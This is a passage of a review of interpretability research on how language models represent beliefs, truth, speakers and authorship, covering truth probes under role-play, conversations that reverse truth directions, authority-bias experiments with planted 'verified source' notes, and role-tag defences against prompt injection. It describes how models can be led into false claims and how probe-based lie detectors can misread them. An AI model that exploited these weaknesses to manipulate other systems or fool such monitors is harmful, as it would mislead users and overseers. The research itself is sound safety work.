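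This makes the mechanism more useful for tracking sources than its origin in stories about people suggests, because a saved copy of the museum's page can go out of date just as Alice's belief can. It also weakens any claim that the model has a special mechanism for reasoning about minds, although Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional circuits specific to beliefs. Their tasks always had two candidate answers, so the signal might favour the older value without linking it to a particular holder. Testing the model on a text where Alice and Bob hold different outdated beliefs would help show whether the signal makes that link.

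### More characters, longer stories and deeper nesting

The lookback mechanism also appears in some more complex stories. With three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models that Prakash and colleagues tested could still solve the task when no character saw another, and patching revealed the same lookbacks in Qwen. None of the three solved it consistently once some characters could see others. In BigToM, a more varied collection that includes the story about Noor, Llama-3-70B showed similar effects at similar layers. But the ordering identifiers occupied different directions in the activations for the two sets of stories, so a tool built to detect them in one set could fail on the other.

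Behavioural tests suggest that a model's performance on short stories poorly predicts its performance on harder ones. Sahin and colleagues cite work by Sclar and colleagues (2025), who generated stories in which people enter, leave, talk and move things in varied sequences, and searched for the ones that were difficult for models. Accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and to zero for Llama-3.1-70B, which is closely related to the main model in the lookback experiments. Nobody has yet shown whether the lookbacks or some other step fails in these stories.

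Nested beliefs add a further problem, because a question can look deeper than it is. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, give the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, that single event settles the answer. You and colleagues therefore count the events that a question depends on. For a chain of $k$ people, let $s_j$ be the latest event that settles the belief of the first $j$ people in the chain. The question's *effective order* is

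$$r = |\{s_1, \dots, s_k\}|,$$

the number of different events in that list. It is 1 if everyone watched together and 4 if each step depends on a different event. In Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, only 2.5% of the questions with four people had an effective order of 4.

You et al. wrote new questions in which every step depends on a different event, and tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on them. These models are far more capable than those in the patching experiments. With direct prompting, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% for one person's belief to 20.0% for a chain of four. In a small pilot, human participants who could not reread the stories correctly answered about 9% of the questions involving four or five people. When the models were wrong, they often relied on evidence for a shorter chain, as if the question had left out one of the people.

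The models did much better when they only had to record who saw each event and who knew about it, while an ordinary program worked out the answer. On chains of five people, GPT-6 Sol scored 44% with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with this method. The model could extract most of the information from the story, and much of the difficulty was therefore in combining it.

There is a little evidence about how models represent nested beliefs internally. Steele and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represented the colour in the same place for "Anna thinks Ben thinks" as for a simple belief. In a different Qwen model, a separate component selected the nested belief. Each result comes from a single model and covers only two levels of nesting.

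### The story's facts and the model's own view

The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper promises the beliefs of "self and others", but their "self" is the reader who knows all the facts of the story. A reader can follow those facts without believing them. Suppose a novel has the Louvre move to Rome, while one of its characters, Ana, has heard that it moved to Madrid:

| Question | Answer | What it reflects |
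|---|---|---|
| Where is the Louvre in the novel? | Rome | The story's facts |
| Where does Ana think it is? | Madrid | A character's belief |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris | The model's own view, if it has one |

The experiments on Noor's pitcher involve only the first two kinds of question. The model learned nothing about that pitcher in training, so it has no view of its own to conflict with the story. A probe that identifies almond milk as the reader's answer might identify Rome in the same way.

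Zhu and colleagues interpret the reader's view as the model's own belief given everything in the story. This interpretation is reasonable if the model treats the story as a report about the world, as an assistant might treat a museum's web page. It is less convincing for a novel, and the probes do not distinguish the two cases.

The objection doesn't apply to the lookback results, which concern only how the model connects a character to a claim. Steele and colleagues likewise take no position on whether the model has beliefs. They use "reality" to mean whatever the text presents as real, and the models usually answered with the colour that was real in this sense when the question mentioned neither Anna nor reality. The same default could lead an assistant to repeat a document's mistake as fact.

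Later work has begun to include what a model learned in training. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying other models, distinguishes between world knowledge, personal belief, and belief attributed to someone else. The system located attention heads for the two kinds of belief in Pythia, a family of small open-weight models, and found similar heads in OLMo. A probe could classify a question as one of the three kinds, and the system then strengthened the matching head while the model answered.

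Truth probes test more directly for what the model itself represents as true, which the kind of question someone has asked does not establish. A fair test needs texts like the novel, where the story and the training data conflict.

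## Whether a model has a belief of its own apart from the role it plays

Suppose a model plays Ana, the character in the novel who has heard that the Louvre moved to Madrid. If a reader asks her where the museum is, the right answer in character is "Madrid". If the model also has a belief of its own, its activations should still mark Paris as the true location while it says "Madrid".

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements for calling a model's internal state belief-like. *Accuracy* means the state is mostly right on questions the model ought to be able to answer. *Coherence* means the state treats a statement and its negation as opposites, and does not change when a statement is reworded. *Uniformity* means the state takes the same form across subjects such as cities and numbers. *Use* means the state helps determine what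 the model writes. A model can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' claim that a program built to predict the next word cannot have beliefs. They answer that these critics confuse the goal of training with the means a system finds to reach it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people still keep track of what is true, at least some of the time.

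They leave stability over time for later work, but it is essential when a model plays roles. The model's belief about the closing time ought to change if the museum corrects its web page, because the page is evidence, but not if the model is told to speak as Ana, because that instruction is no evidence about the museum. A model therefore has its own belief that $p$, in the sense required for a belief record, if it has a state that researchers can read, that tracks whether $p$ is true, that guides what the model does, and that does not change when the model only voices someone else.

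### What a truth probe responds to

Researchers usually look for such a state with a *truth probe*, a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. These probes classify new statements of the same kind very well, but truth rarely varies independently of other properties. Training statements have to concern settled facts, so "true", "easy to check online" and "believed by most Westerners" apply to nearly the same sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. Adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced its accuracy to between 40% and 60%.

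A probe may also respond to how likely a sentence is to appear in print, or to how well it fits the text around it. True statements tend to occur near other true statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) argues from experiments on artificial data that this pattern is enough to produce a truth direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier sentences changed the output of truth probes, often even when they were irrelevant to whether the statement was true. A belief probe's output should change when the context adds a relevant premise, since the model should update on it, but not when the premise is irrelevant.

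For role-play, the most important objection is that a probe may track expected behaviour rather than truth. Developers train assistants to answer correctly, so "this is true" and "this is what I should say here" usually coincide. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in Llama 3.3 70B with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." It scored probes by AUROC, which is how often a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes that scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on scored only about 0.55 under this prompt. The prompt would not have affected a probe that tracked only truth, while a probe that tracked only expected behaviour would have ranked false statements above true ones. A score near chance fits neither, and the probes may have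 picked up some of both.

Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on facts about the world could sort statements about fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A person would also call that sentence true, meaning true in the story, so a high probe score does not show that a model takes a claim to be true of the real world.

A probe trained on every kind of statement, including those under the dishonesty prompt, did well on all of them, so the activations contain a general direction. But steering along that direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of statement improved them. The direction that worked most uniformly across statements was therefore not the one that most influenced the output.

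### Playing Darwin

Historical figures are convenient for testing role-play because historians know roughly what they believed. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves, an idea physicists have since abandoned. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, collected such statements for ten historical figures and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they compared 120 false statements the character would have believed with 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, an internal state that tracks only truth should be the same for both sets, whichever character the model plays.

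They placed each statement in the user's turn, read the activations at its last token, and rescaled the probe so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. The main model, Llama 3.3 70B, stayed in character in every answer about its identity when given only a prompt describing the character, and in 98% of such answers after training on 300 in-character answers.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tried two stronger treatments. In the first, *Open Character Training*, researchers write a short account of a character's voice and outlook, train the model to prefer answers that fit this account, and then train the model further on self-descriptions in character. The second trains the model on one narrow kind of harmful answer, here bad medical advice, with no character involved. This causes *emergent misalignment*, in which the model expresses harmful views on unrelated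 subjects. Llama never gave clearly misaligned answers to open-ended questions before this training, but did so 6% of the time after it.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model would stand by a false claim by putting the claim in the model's own turn, as if the model had already said it (a *prefill*), and then asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. They adapted both tests from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which studied how firmly models hold false facts that researchers train into them.

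| Treatment of Llama 3.3 70B | Move towards "true" on the probe | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models trained on in-character answers spoke fluently as Darwin but showed little commitment to the aether. They defended 65% of statements that were true both then and now. They often stayed in character when they gave up a false claim, so a low rate of defence does not mean that they had dropped the role. The probe loosely predicted which false claims the models would defend. They defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below the average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

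The probe figures are not strictly comparable, because the +0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them, while the other two rows use the characters' own errors. Elsewhere, Sturgeon and colleagues give the difference between the movements of the two kinds of falsehood as +0.124 at layer 30 of 80; at layer 56 it is +0.201. The later layer is more reliable, because a probe trained on plain text dropped to chance at layers 24 to 30 when the statements appeared in chat format. The three treatments ranked in the same order on Qwen 3 8B, at +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15.

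Some evidence suggests that the probe responds to likelihood. After the model was trained on in-character answers, the characters' errors scored +0.43 on the scale, up only 0.05 from about +0.38, which was already well above ordinary falsehoods. Educated people once believed these errors, and such errors tend to sound plausible.

Likelihood does not seem to explain everything, though. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to tell what a character would have believed from what the character would have rejected, and it was right 95% of the time. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This alone is weak evidence, because Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two probes poorly predicts whether one works on the other's data. But before any role-play, the truth probe also gave nearly the same score to falsehoods the character would have believed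 and falsehoods the character would have rejected. Llama therefore seems to represent what Darwin would have endorsed separately from what is true, much as a belief record separates a claim's holder from its status.

### Conversations that reverse the direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B, another open-weight model. They gave it yes-or-no questions, completed each one with both possible answers, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, their measure is

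$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right],$$

where $a_i^+$ is the factual answer and $a_i^-$ the other one. A negative margin means that the probe places the false answers on the "factual" side.

Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers, which was enough to turn the margin for basic science questions negative. Their probe might have been detecting which answer the situation called for, so they trained a new one on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. The new probe had to find a direction that tracked the factual answer in both cases.

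Even this direction reversed in longer conversations. In one of them, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Afterwards the margin was still positive for basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The accuracy of the model's answers followed the same pattern:

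| Questions about | With no conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99% | 95% (in both) |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The chakra conversation is a fairer test than questions like "Do you experience qualia?", because that question has no agreed answer and Lampinen and colleagues had to choose one to count as factual.

The researchers replayed both conversations to Gemma from scripts it had not written, as though it had taken part. A live conversation about consciousness had much the same effect. They also replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one insisting it was conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma alternated between the two sides. Both speakers share one transcript, so new evidence can hardly explain the swings.

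Stories had far less effect than the conversations did. When the model's turn contained a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about that subject barely moved. A story about a conscious model with Gemma's own name had a larger effect.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play rather than changes of belief. As evidence, they report that adding one exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the model criticises its earlier answers, partly undid the reversal. If they are right, the direction marks what is correct for the model's role, and a probe for the model's own belief would need to detect something else. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so greater capability may not remove them.

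### Why role-play looks shallow in one case and deep in the other

Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama a role and found that its truth direction hardly moved. Lampinen and colleagues explain reversals in Gemma by the role it was playing. The experiments differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | Historical characters | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Where the probe reads | The end of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn |
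| What the probe learned from | Plain true and false statements | Questions in an empty prompt and on opposite day |
| What the scores are set against | The averages for ordinary true and false statements | The other answer to the same question |
| Length of context | A description of the character, or up to 32 short questions and answers | Several turns on the topic of the test |

An obvious possible explanation is where the reading is taken. At the end of a user's statement, the model has read someone else's claim, whereas at "Yes" or "No" it is partway through its own answer, where what is true and what the role calls for are easy to confuse. However, Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they repeated their scoring with the statements in the model's turn. They did not use answers to questions, so this weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

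Calibration also doesn't seem to hide a reversal. Setting the scale by ordinary statements removes any shift that affects all statements equally, but a reversal confined to one topic would still show. Lampinen and colleagues' basic questions serve a similar purpose, and they stayed on the correct side, so the two experiments agree on ordinary facts.

The choice of layer matters in general, but it cannot explain the conflict. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the truth direction for the same statement with and without a passage of context in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were almost at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle ones. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, they diverged again in the later layers of three of the models. However, Sturgeon and colleagues found little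 movement at a late layer, while Lampinen and colleagues found reversals at every layer where their probe worked, from about a third of the way through the model.

The remaining possible explanation is the content of the context. In the chakra conversation, the model's own earlier turns assert the kind of claim that the questions then test. The historical characters had usually said nothing about the claims they were tested on. All fifteen shared the same 300 training questions, which included "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?" and could hardly cover each character's particular errors. The stories put the relevant content in the model's turn without committing the model to it, and they had little effect. Either a role or the claims alone seem to have a weak effect, while a model that has already argued for a claim in its own voice shifts a great deal.

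This is a conjecture drawn from two models and a few conversations. Researchers could test it by having a model defend the aether as Darwin over several turns and then reading the same model both ways.

### When a model stands by a wrong answer

A model can also go on giving a wrong answer when it has no role to play. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict which of Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions were correct. Tran then froze the probe and applied it to the model's answers after a follow-up message from the user. The readout at turn $t$ is

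$$s_t = \sigma(v^\top \tilde{h}_t),$$

where $\tilde{h}_t$ is the average activation over the words of the answer, rescaled to a standard range, $v$ is the fixed set of weights from the first turn, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

If $s_t$ measured truth, it should rise when a wrong answer becomes right and otherwise stay about the same. It rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. But it also rose by an average of 0.38 on 81 questions that the model got wrong both at first and when the user asked again. On 67 of these, the model gave exactly the same answer twice. Tran calls it a *persistence readout* because it tracks the answer the model keeps, but the name does not fit every case. The readout rose by 0.32 on the other 14 questions, where the answer changed but was still wrong. It fell by 0.35 when a user talked the model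 out of a correct answer, although the model now had a new answer to keep.

Part of the rise comes from the method. The probe had been fitted to these same questions and classified them almost perfectly, so the scores for wrong answers started near zero and had little room to fall. When Tran tested questions that the probe had not seen, the average rise on answers that stayed wrong was still 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B, after Tran removed some stray repeated text from the Llama answers. The result did not hold for the other four models, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. Tran also did not change the activations, so the readout may accompany persistence without causing it.

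Yang and Jia (2025) made such changes in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", and collected wrong answers such as Hillary Clinton. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to separate questions, such as where Clinton was born, ruled it out, so that the model could in principle have caught the mistake. Then they let the model continue writing after its answer and checked whether it took the answer back.

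Yang and Jia call this *retraction*, but it is narrower than retraction in a truth maintenance system, because taking back an answer need not change any other conclusion. The models took back at most 26% of these wrong answers, and Olmo2-7B took back only 1.5% of its wrong answers about the children of lesser-known parents. A truth probe trained on other trivia questions predicted poorly whether an answer was correct, but predicted much better whether the model would take it back.

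They then steered the activations at the last token of the answer. Pushing towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones, and pushing towards "correct" reduced retraction almost to zero. Some of this effect came from how long the model kept writing. On questions like the one about New York, Llama 3.1 8B normally stopped right after its answer 74% of the time. When pushed towards "incorrect", it almost never stopped there, and it often added details such as a birthplace, which could expose the mistake.

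Steering also changed the information that later tokens received from the answer. Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer to keep Llama writing. This alone raised the retraction rate for wrong answers to 57%. They then copied parts of a steered run into an unsteered one. Copying the attention weights, which set how strongly the model attends to each token, raised the rate only to 59%. Copying the value vectors, which carry the content that attention passes on, raised it to 98%, about the same as full steering.

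Two things could therefore count as these models' belief about Clinton. One is the birthplace they give when asked, which rules her out as an answer. The other is their internal state just after they write her name, which often marks the answer as correct and controls whether they later reject it. A truth maintenance system would put both claims in one network, where the problem solver could record the contradiction. In these models, the birthplace is stored in the weights and may have no effect until the model writes it down. Training can bring the two closer together. After Yang and Jia trained Llama to reject its wrong answers, it rejected 85% of them, up from 26%, and the probe's scores agreed better with the facts. The original steering directions still controlled whether it rejected an answer.

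### Which conditions hold, and where

Several open-weight models have a readable internal state that correlates with the truth of plain factual statements in short prompts. This state mostly stays the same under role-play, both for basic facts in the middle of a strange conversation and for the errors of a historical character the model is prompted to play. It changes when the statements concern the subject of a conversation in which the model has already taken a side. Open Character Training and emergent misalignment also change it, but they alter the model's weights, so they may affect what the model believes as well as the role it plays.

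The evidence that a state guides behaviour comes mainly from other states. The direction that Yang and Jia steered controls whether a model stands by an answer, but it poorly predicts whether the answer is correct. Ying and colleagues' general direction tracks truth across many subjects, but steering along it did not help. The reading from Sturgeon and colleagues' probe barely changed while the model played Darwin, but their only evidence linking it to behaviour was a modest correlation. Nobody has yet shown that a single state tracks truth, guides behaviour and remains stable when the model takes on a role.

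It is reasonable to say that a large model playing Ana still has something like its own belief that the Louvre is in Paris. The case for such a belief is much weaker when the model has been defending a claim for several turns, and a lie detector set up on short prompts could classify that claim as sincere and true. Asking again in a new conversation removes the role. Gemma answered most of the chakra questions correctly when no conversation came before them. But a new conversation doesn't correct errors the model already had before the conversation. Tran took the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B kept getting wrong and asked them again in a new chat, and the model got all of them wrong again.

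## Speakers: whether a model distinguishes a user's claim from a cited source's

When the user says that Ana thinks the museum closes at five, Ana is the holder of the claim about the closing time. The user is its *speaker*, the person or text that presents it to the assistant. The holder and the speaker are often the same, as when the museum's page gives its own hours. The assistant needs to know the speaker because it usually has to decide how far to trust a claim before it can check it, and a museum's page deserves more trust on opening hours than a visitor's memory.

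### What a role tag records

Chat systems record the speaker with *role tags*, the special tokens that open each message. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a tag also conveys how much authority the text has. For example, a model can take instructions from a user's message but should treat a tool's output only as information.

A database would keep the speaker in a typed field, which accepts only certain values and which ordinary text cannot alter. A tag is weaker because it sits in the same stream as the text it describes. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that neither a token's position nor a marker in the stream can guarantee who wrote the text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that only a few tokens indicate the role, so the signal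 may fade over a long document.

Li and colleagues measured this fading in Qwen3.8-27B by putting identical text in different roles. The difference between the user and system versions of a message was half as large in the last third of the message as in the first. Across their 25 models, switching between the user and system tags typically changed next-token predictions only one to three times as much as changing an ordinary word in the sentence before the message.

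The role may also be stored relative to the current speaker. *Slot Machines* (2026) studied conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing people. During the user's turns, one part of the activations represented people the user had mentioned earlier. During the assistant's turns, the same part represented people the assistant had mentioned earlier, and no part was fixed to "mentioned by the user".

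Most behavioural work on role tags concerns instructions rather than claims, but it does show how much a tag affects a model's response when the wording stays the same. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain prose. They compared how often the models followed an instruction in the system message with how often they followed the same instruction when both were in the user's message. The system tag made three models more likely to comply, by up to 45 percentage points, made little difference in two, and made the other three less likely to comply.

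*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) also varied the order of the instructions and whether a plain-text label named their source. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, when an operator's policy came first, models followed it over the competing instruction less often if it was in the real system message than if it was labelled text in a user message. This held for all 14 open-weight models, with or without reasoning, and the difference ranged from 6 to 49 points. The drop may be partly because the chat formats also put descriptions of the available tools in the system message. It did not appear in tasks about output format.

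### The same wrong answer from two speakers

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) describe an assistant that gives a museum's closing time correctly, then changes it because a web page says a different time has been "verified". They directly tested claims attributed to a source and claims made by a user, using trivia questions with one right and one wrong option. In one version, a note before the question said "According to the verified source, the answer is" and gave the wrong option. In the other, the user added after the question, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong option.

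The source's note changed 45% to 88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models. The table gives this rate for five of the models, along with the rise in wrong answers under each version on a separate, matched set of questions:

| Model | Correct answers changed by the source's note | Rise in wrong answers, source (points) | Rise in wrong answers, user (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | +79.3 | +20.8 |
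| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The gap was smaller in Qwen3.5-27B, where the user's claim had 85% of the source's effect, and in OLMo-3.1-32B, where it had 75%. OLMo-2-32B responded about equally to the user and the source. Stronger models have since replaced the three closed ones, and one of those three, Gemini, did not show the weakness.

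Deferring to a source is often sensible, since a reliable page can correct a model's memory. But these models also lost track of the speaker in what they wrote. Asked which planet has a moon called Ophelia, Qwen3.5 first answered Uranus. After the note it wrote, "Ophelia is a moon of Saturn." The note's claim had become the model's own claim, with no mention of a source. (Whether a model can say that a note changed its answer is a question about reliance.)

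### Removing one speaker's influence

A model might treat both notes as the same kind of pressure, only stronger from a source. To find out, Kumar and Chopra averaged a model's activations over prompts with the source's note and subtracted the average over prompts with no note. This gave a source direction, and they found a user direction in the same way. They then removed one direction at a time while the model answered. For an activation $h$ and a direction $\hat{v}$ of length one, the formula is

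$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}.$$

The product $h \cdot \hat{v}$ is how far $h$ extends along the direction, so at $\alpha = 1$ nothing remains along it. As a control, they removed an *assistant direction*, the difference between a model's activations in its default persona and when it plays other characters. The results show the change in how often the model agreed with the wrong answer, in percentage points:

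| Model | Direction removed | Source's claim | User's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| OLMo-2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
| | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |
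| | Assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

Qwen3.5 separates the two speakers most clearly, since each direction mostly affects agreement with its own speaker. The separation in OLMo-3.1 is partial, because removing the user direction doesn't change agreement with the source, but removing the source direction reduces agreement with the user as much as removing the user direction does. Models also agreed with the user less often than with the source before any direction was removed, so agreement with the user had less room to fall. That can't explain the result for GPT-OSS, where removing the source direction slightly increased agreement with the user.

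Kumar and Chopra draw no conclusion about separate speakers from OLMo-2, because removing the assistant direction reduced agreement with the source as much as removing the source direction did. They did not run this comparison on Gemma-4, which follows sources readily. Removing a related direction, fitted to prompts in which a source endorsed either answer, reduced Gemma-4's agreement with a wrong source only from 58.7% to 55.8%. The direction seems to encode that someone has endorsed an answer without determining whether the model agrees.

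The separation is surprising because the source and user directions are nearly parallel. Removing one leaves only $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the other's length, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them. In GPT-OSS, $c$ is 0.995, so removing the source direction also removes about 90% of the user direction's length. Kumar and Chopra offer the interpretation that the large shared part marks that someone endorses the claim, and the small remainder marks who.

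Another result fits the idea of a shared part. Kumar and Chopra added the direction fitted to sources while a user repeatedly pressed a false assumption, with no source involved. Among conversations where the model had at first resisted, the share in which it gave in rose from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen3.5. Some of the increase may reflect damage to the model, because the scoring counted any failure to correct the user as giving in, and the steered GPT-OSS fell into repetitive loops in one published conversation.

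### Changing the speaker without changing the text

Removing a whole direction may disrupt more than the identity of the speaker. Kumar and Chopra therefore built a narrower intervention, the *attribution patch*. They averaged activations over the words of each note and subtracted the average for neutral text, which gave a shift $s$ for the source and a shift $u$ for the user. They then took the difference between the two and removed whatever lay along their average:

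$$p = (s-u) - \frac{(s-u)\cdot a}{a\cdot a}\,a, \quad \text{where } a = \tfrac{1}{2}(s+u).$$

They rescaled $p$ to length one, then subtracted a multiple of it at the words of a source's note to make the model treat the claim more like a user's. They also added it at the words of a user's note to do the reverse. Both changes had the intended effect on 512 new questions in all three models tested. In GPT-OSS, with a note that named the speaker and then quoted the claim, the model without these changes favoured the wrong answer 50 points more often for a source than for a user. Subtracting lowered agreement with the source by 30.5 points, and adding raised agreement with the user by 32.0.

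This experiment also addressed two confounds in the original notes, which differed in wording and in position. Moving the note from after the answer options to before the question changed little. Wording mattered much more:

| Wording of the note | Gap between source and user in Qwen3.5 / GPT-OSS / OLMo-3.1 (points) | Share of the gap closed by the patch |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sentence | 34.8 / 86.5 / 58.8 | 55% / 61% / 57% |
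| "The speaker is…", then the claim | 20.1 / 50.0 / 34.0 | 55% / 61% / 57% |
| "Speaker identity:" and "Speaker claim:" | 15.6 / 38.9 / 26.5 | 55% / 60% / 56% |

The patch closed about the same share of the gap each time, so its effect does not depend on one phrasing. But the gap was more than twice as large when the note was an ordinary sentence as when it looked like a database record.

All three wordings still confound the speaker's identity with apparent authority. The source is always a "verified expert", while the user is either just "the user" or an expert who is "pretty sure". The patch may therefore change how authoritative the speaker seems as well as who it is, and Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that it may not isolate identity. Authority clearly matters, because a note with the wording "one source suggests" changed far fewer answers than one citing a verified source. Pairing a verified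 user with an unverified web page would help separate identity from authority.

The source direction also affected agreement outside the trivia notes. When Kumar and Chopra put the claim in a system message or a block of retrieved text, removing the source direction cut agreement by 20 to 31 points in four models, compared with 4 to 5 points for the user direction. These figures come from the best layer tried for each case, so they are probably somewhat too high.

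### A speaker worked out from the words

The "verified source" in these experiments was only a phrase. The original note came with no document or evidence of verification, so the models had to infer the speaker's identity and standing from the sentence itself. More generally, Ye and colleagues used role probes to show that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on how a text sounds than on its tag.

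A difference in language is another surface cue that helps. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models prioritized the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages, though the average gain was only 3 points. A change of language doesn't indicate which instruction has authority, but it may make the boundary between the two instructions easier to notice.

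Models distinguish speakers internally, and in at least three open-weight models the distinction affects which claims they accept. The tag is a kind of record of who is speaking, but the attribution is partly reconstructed because the model combines the tag with wording, style and position to infer the speaker.

### Marking the speaker in the embeddings

Some researchers have tried to make the record harder to lose by building the role into each token's *embedding*, the vector with which the model starts. Wu and colleagues gave each of four roles (system, user, outside data and the model's output) a learned vector. If token $x$ has role $r$, its starting vector becomes

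$$e = E_{\text{tok}}[x] + E_{\text{seg}}[r].$$

The surrounding software supplies $r$, so text on a web page cannot change it. Wu and colleagues reported that models trained this way were better at ignoring instructions they should not follow, with average gains of up to 15.75% and 18.68% on two benchmarks. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the design with a second learned vector for each role.

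*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embedding of every data token. It splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(-x_2, x_1)$. The dot product of the old and new pairs is $-x_1x_2 + x_2x_1 = 0$, so a word's embedding as data is always perpendicular to its embedding as an instruction. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters to learn, but the model needs further training to use it.

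The test placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the first case and ignored it in the second. ASIDE scored between 12.3 and 44.1 points higher than ordinary models that already had special tokens and a prompt explaining which part was which. Wu and colleagues' learned vectors did not consistently improve on those same models.

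Probes on Llama 3.1 8B suggest a reason. With either method, a linear probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the start of the network. In later layers, the probe's accuracy fell to about the ordinary model's level with the learned vectors but stayed higher with ASIDE. When Zverev and colleagues gave the misplaced instruction the embeddings of a real instruction and changed nothing else, the model followed it almost twice as often, so the marking itself affects behaviour.

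Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only on single exchanges, with two roles and models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) proposes a larger change, in which each role has its own parallel stream and the model needs no tags to separate messages.

All these designs record the channel through which a text arrived, so they still don't mark Ana's words separately when the user quotes her. A "data" mark also doesn't show whether a claim is true. Kumar and Chopra point out that an assistant could refuse every instruction in a document and still believe what the document says.

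## Authorship: whether a model recognises its own words

A role tag marks the assistant's turn, but the model may not have written the text that follows it, because a developer can prefill the turn. Suppose the museum's page lists a closing time of six o'clock, but a developer prefills "The museum closes at five". If the user then asks the assistant "Did you say that?", the question could mean several things.

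A model *generated* a text if it picked the words itself, one token at a time. It *intended* a word, in a sense thin enough to test, if its activations already favoured that word before the word appeared. It *endorses* a claim if it would put the claim forward again in its own voice. The answers can differ:

| What happened | Generated? | Intended? | Endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
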